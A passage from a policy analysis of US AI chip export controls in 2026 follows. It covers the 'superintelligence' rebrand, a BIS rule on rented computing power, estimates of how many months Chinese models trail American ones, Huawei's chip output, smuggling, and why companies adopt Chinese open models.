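The new name probably does not mean that the government expects superintelligence soon. Trump gave his reasons again on 4 December, saying, "It's not artificial, it's super". He called the new term much more accurate, which makes sense only if he was describing existing systems. He added that AI might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful with it, but that is not a forecast. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

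Agencies also seem to have applied it as only a change of vocabulary. BIS's *News and Updates* page includes an announcement about the UAE dated 10 July 2026, more than two months before Trump's order. It already refers to "SI chips" but still mentions an "Artificial Intelligence Cooperation framework". Most likely, someone went back and replaced "AI" with "SI" wherever it was not part of a name. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some other agencies still write "AI", even though Trump has called people who refuse the new term "the enemy".

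The change does make official statements about superintelligence harder to interpret. Before September 2026, an official who said that America had to win the race to superintelligence was making a claim about the future of AI, and one could ask when it would happen and what would follow. After September, the same sentence might only mean that America should sell more data centres. The 12 million TPP threshold is better evidence of what the administration expects than the name is, but it is also ambiguous. A limit on rented computing power would help preserve an American lead if AGI were close, but BIS's stated purpose is just to stop companies from getting around the controls on physical shipments.

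### Early reactions and the comment period

The first detailed reactions came from lawyers, who had to advise clients within three days of seeing the text. Morrison Foerster expects major consequences for many industries. It suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method for adding up linked data centres, and that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

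Morrison Foerster's sharpest criticism is of several assertions BIS makes in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. The firm calls these assertions significant but contestable. An operator that had rented out chips in reliance on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would want to contest any suggestion that it had broken the law. If BIS can reinterpret old arrangements, companies will have less reason to trust its current guidance.

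BIS has published an FAQ and instructions for the reports that exempt American companies' purchases, and warns that the instructions may change. It is holding its annual conference for exporters on 11 and 12 January 2027.

Like the Diffusion Rule, this is an interim final rule, and comments are due by 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold need licences by 17 February, so BIS has four weeks to read the comments and change the threshold before then.

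## What the evidence shows about capability, chip supply and adoption

Both policies rest on factual claims that are at least partly checkable. Supporters of the Diffusion Rule thought that computing power decides who has the best models. Supporters of exports thought that buyers who can't get American chips turn to Huawei, and that customers stay with whatever they adopt first. The evidence about models is much better than the evidence about chips, because anyone can test a model, while companies and smugglers have reasons to hide chips.

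### How far behind Chinese models are

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which it presented as comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. Two months later, the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) more accurately described China as still closing the gap.

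The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* gives coding scores, based on which results people prefer, of 1,679 for Kimi K3 and 1,631 for Fable 5. If the scores work like chess ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, people preferred Kimi K3's work about 57% of the time. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, Kimi K3 got about 39% right, while some American models got close to 90%. A useful estimate of capability therefore has to combine many tests.

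On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The data run to December 2025.

Converting score gaps into months is hard because scores rise in jumps as developers release new models. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three methods. The first dates a Chinese model's lag from the last American model that scored lower, which overstates the lag. The second dates it from the first American model that scored higher, which understates it. The third fits smooth lines to both countries' scores.

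DeepSeek's R1 shows how much the estimated lag depends on the comparison. R1 scored about 139 in January 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored about 137 four months earlier, and o1 about 143 one month earlier, so R1 was either four months behind or one, depending on which model is used. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and on that trend R1 was about three months behind. R1's score is also uncertain by about two points either way, which could lengthen or shorten that estimate by nearly two months.

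Chinese models then fell further behind. R1 had been about 3 points behind the best American model, but by the end of 2025 the gap was almost 9 points, or seven to eight months on the trend. Between July and December, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek released four models that all scored about 145, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the American frontier to 154. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's models and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that year and also found them behind.

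Some of the gap closed in 2026. In April, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Zhipu, a Beijing company also called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. Epoch AI has also compared open models with closed ones and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. This is a fair substitute for comparing Chinese models with American ones because the best open models have mostly been Chinese.

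That average corresponds to 8 index points, which would be seven months on the 14-point trend. Either the frontier rose faster in 2026 or the way of counting months makes the lag look short. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guessed that the model was six months behind, a shorter lag than before, but added that "the months are denser now". If AI improves faster, a lag of the same length means a larger difference in ability.

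Several groups have measured hacking skills separately. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute found recent open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, gives Epoch AI's figure for the lag of a later Zhipu model, GLM-5.3.

| Measured by | Models that trail | Lag in months | Tasks |
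|---|---|---:|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023–2025 | 7 (range 4–14) | General |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 | General |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 | General |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 | Hacking |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 | General |
| UK institute, in Clark | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 | Hacking |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 | Hacking |

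Other measures suggest a much smaller gap between the best American and Chinese models. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

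Percentages like these depend heavily on how hard the tests are. On one public set of competition mathematics problems, CAISI recorded 98.6% for GLM-5.2 and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scores so high that the test can show almost no difference between the models. On an unpublished CAISI test, in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language and pass hidden checks, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The unpublished test is probably the better guide because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, though it covers only one kind of work.

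The newest scores are for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which in October was 3 points behind the best American model on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to 박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, although it had matched an American model on a different index within 93 days. A change in the index or a strong American release could explain the wider gap.

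Most of these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. CAISI did test Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the general public. On a test of building attacks from known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Comparing only public models would have understated America's lead in hacking. Chinese companies may also be holding back better models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the published one.

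Such a lead can be brief. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. By September, an American developer was reporting that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that had seemed too dangerous to release five months earlier, according to a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China.

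Most 2026 results fit a lag of four to eight months. The lag grew during 2025, then shrank, and is now close to its average since 2023. For comparison, the Diffusion Rule's caps would have kept approved foreign operators about a year behind the leaders in chips. A Swiss company under those caps could still have downloaded Kimi K3, a model about six months behind.

### Does computing power decide the frontier?

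Nobody has a full count of the world's AI chips. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and colleagues listed the AI supercomputers they could find and estimated that the United States hosted about 75% of the listed computing power and China about 15%. The list covered only 10–20% of the world total, and Chinese owners have good reasons to keep clusters out of public view, so China's share may be higher.

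The growth rates that supporters of the rule cited make it possible to estimate how long a lag this ratio should produce. Lin and Heim put the computing power needed for a given result at half as much every eight months. Anthropic cited an estimate that Chinese developers were tripling their training compute each year. Together, these rates multiply what a Chinese developer can do by about 8.5 a year:

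3 × 2^(12/8) ≈ 8.5

At that pace, a developer makes up a fivefold shortfall in about nine months, slightly longer than the measured lag. This is decent support for the view that computing power determines the rate of progress at the frontier, though the calculation is crude and the fivefold ratio is uncertain.

Individual models fit that view badly. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the number of operations used to train six models. Epoch AI labels some of these estimates speculative.

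| Model | Developer | Released | Training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |

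Grok 3 took almost 90 times as many operations to train as R1 and scored about the same. Grok 4 took about 120 times as many as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored 2 points higher, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Better algorithms over the four months between those two releases would explain only a 1.4-fold difference in training operations.

The Diffusion Rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. By these estimates, xAI passed that threshold five weeks after BIS published the rule, while Alibaba came within a few months of the frontier using 15% of the threshold amount. The number of operations was therefore already an unreliable sign of which models were dangerous or valuable in 2025.

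Part of the explanation is that these figures mostly leave out experiments, failed runs and the chips that serve customers, where a company with more computing power has a large advantage. Another part may be distillation, training one model on another's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that federal investigators found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers from American frontier models. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of this, but analysts don't think it is the only explanation. Chinese companies also had a strong reason to make their methods efficient.

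How much of China's progress comes from distillation matters for both policies. If much of it does, chip controls leave open one of the main ways that China keeps up, and selling access to American models worldwide gives Chinese developers more places to collect those models' answers. Some of China's progress would also depend on American computing power. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China can do with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from the United States, including smuggled chips and distillation. A lag in months combines the two, so it can't show how fast China would advance if American companies slowed down or guarded their models better.

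### Huawei's output, smuggled chips and rented ones

BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If all were Ascend 910Cs, they would have the processing performance of about 150,000 H100s. That equals the Diffusion Rule's basic three-year allowance for three of the more than one hundred middle-tier countries. Kessler was defending the controls, so he had a reason to emphasise Huawei's weakness.

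That September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Even if Huawei met that target, the chips would match only 120,000 to 180,000 of Nvidia's B300s.

The supply of both processors and memory limits Huawei's production. Chinese factories make advanced processors on older machines, and many come out defective. Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory, but in December 2024 the United States restricted foreign suppliers' sales of it to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued in September 2025 that memory had become the tighter limit. If so, a new Chinese memory factory could raise Huawei's output faster than its past production suggests.

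Past output is also a poor guide to what China can make by itself. CSIS reported in 2025 that Huawei had used shell companies to get TSMC to make more than 2 million dies for its Ascend chips. Each 910C uses two dies, so these were enough for up to a million chips before assembly losses. Some of the chips that Huawei sold as a Chinese alternative therefore contained dies from the Taiwanese factories that supply Nvidia.

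Estimates of smuggling are even rougher because smugglers don't report their shipments. In 2025, CNAS used court cases, press reports and market evidence to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If the middle estimate is right and most of the chips were as powerful as an H100, smugglers may have brought in about as much processing performance in 2024 as Huawei produced in 2025 by Kessler's figure. But the true number of chips could be less than a tenth of the middle estimate.

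This range supports the rule's worldwide licence requirement better than its caps on vetted companies. It also weakens the claim that chip controls force Chinese buyers to choose Huawei, because many evidently found a way to keep buying from Nvidia.

There is no comparable public figure for rented chips. The chip sales linked to Megaspeed would be equivalent to nearly 300,000 H200s, but it isn't clear which of them reached China and which stayed abroad for Chinese customers to rent. Until November 2026, an operator in Malaysia did not generally have to tell Washington who its tenants were. BIS should get its first proper count from the licence applications it now requires. Any estimate of China's share based on location counts these chips in Malaysia's total, although Chinese developers may be using them.

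### Did buyers turn to Huawei?

In January 2025, Amodei knew of no noteworthy cluster of Ascend chips outside China. The clearest attempt to build one since then was in Malaysia, where a deputy minister announced a national AI system with 3,000 Ascend chips in May 2025, a week after BIS warned companies worldwide about using them. Her office retracted the remarks a day later. Even if the chips had performed as well as the 910C, all 3,000 would have equalled fewer than 2,300 H100s.

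The Gulf states are a better test of what denied buyers do, because the 2023 controls were enforced there. G42 did not get its first large licence until six months after the Abu Dhabi campus was announced. The UAE reportedly agreed to cut its AI ties with China instead of replacing Nvidia with Huawei. A small country without the UAE's money and influence might have decided differently, but it would still have needed Huawei to have spare chips.

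American restrictions lasted longest in China, and buyers there did turn to Huawei, partly because Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 and held up imports of its H200 in 2025 and 2026, when Washington was willing to sell both. Switching was hard even for DeepSeek, one of China's best teams. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, despite encouragement from officials to use them, and had gone back to Nvidia's for training.

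Sacks's claim that refused buyers turn to Huawei "every time" therefore has little support for 2025 and 2026. The evidence doesn't rule out a weaker version. If Huawei solves its memory problem and Chinese demand eases, a refused buyer in 2028 may have an alternative that the UAE lacked.

### Chinese models, at home on American chips

Chinese models have spread much further than Chinese chips. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, found that Chinese models made up about 17% of the site's downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Downloads are weak evidence of use, since a company may download a model a hundred times for testing or download it once and serve a million customers.

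OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to more than 400 models, can measure use more directly. OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in December 2025 that Chinese open models had made up about 13% of its weekly traffic on average over a year, and nearly 30% in some weeks. By June 2026 GLM-5.2 was among its ten most-used models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). But OpenRouter's customers like to compare models and prices. Its figures also leave out companies that run a model on their own machines, which would raise China's share, and companies' large direct contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic, which would lower it.

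Price is a large part of Chinese models' appeal. A CNAS report, which Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026) presents in Chinese translation, found Chinese models up to 17 times cheaper than comparable American ones on OpenRouter. The House Homeland Security Committee received documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor. The committees concluded that American companies choose Chinese open models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models, and that no American open model competes on both price and performance.

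These companies are in the United States, where no export control applied, so they had no trouble buying American AI, yet they chose Chinese models. The export argument's claim that restrictions drive customers to China therefore explains little of this adoption. Lifting chip caps would not have prevented it, though cheaper American open models might have.

These models also run on American chips. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on H200s and two kinds of Blackwell chip, and a foreign ministry could do the same.

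### How easily customers switch

Early adoption does not seem to have locked many customers in. OpenAI and its American competitors reached the market first, but within a year or two many customers had evidently switched to Chinese models or at least added them as a second supplier. OpenRouter's data also suggest that lock-in is weak. Even among its most loyal groups of users, who had started with a new model that suited them unusually well, only about 40% were still using it five months later, though some of the others may have left OpenRouter rather than the model.

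The House Homeland Security Committee nevertheless fears lock-in to Chinese AI models. It compares them with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. Developers can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products, so a company may not know that it depends on a Chinese one. The committee says replacing these models can take months of work.

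Taking months to switch models is a real burden, but mobile operators needed years to remove Huawei's equipment. A hospital that has adapted a model to its records and tested it for safety will be slower to switch than a programmer who uses whichever model is cheapest that week.

Researchers at a Chinese state academy have made almost the same argument as Sacks and Lutnick. The committee quotes their proposal to combine cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" to create lasting dependence. It also reports that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. But a company that has already downloaded a model can keep running it. Beijing could withhold the next version, though this would hurt only customers without a good American or European replacement.

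DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei's Ascend chips suggests that customers are more strongly tied to chips than to the rest of the American package. This supports the case for exporting Nvidia's hardware, but not the case for exporting the other parts.

### No test of the caps

BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule's caps, so nobody can observe their effects. Swiss companies have been able to buy as many Nvidia chips as they could afford, so the absence of a large Huawei cluster in Switzerland doesn't show that caps would have been harmless. Nor does China's lag of about half a year show that caps would have failed, since they applied to other countries and could have affected China only by reducing smuggling and the supply of chips to rent.

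Comparing the months before and after May 2025 doesn't help much either. Microsoft had said in February that customers were already worrying about future caps, so the rule may have affected decisions before anyone had to comply. Too much else changed afterwards, as Washington stopped H20 sales and then allowed them, approved the H200, and briefly cut off Fable 5. Data centres also take a year or more to build, so developers trained many 2026 models on chips ordered under earlier rules.

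The licence requirement that BIS introduced in November 2026 for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries may eventually help show whether controls send customers to China. If Huawei's sales rise in Brazil but not in Mexico, where ordinary buyers still need no licence, that would be some evidence that they do. The comparison would be imperfect, since BIS chose the five countries because it suspected smuggling there, and a Brazilian company that can't get a licence can still rent from an American cloud provider that doesn't need one.
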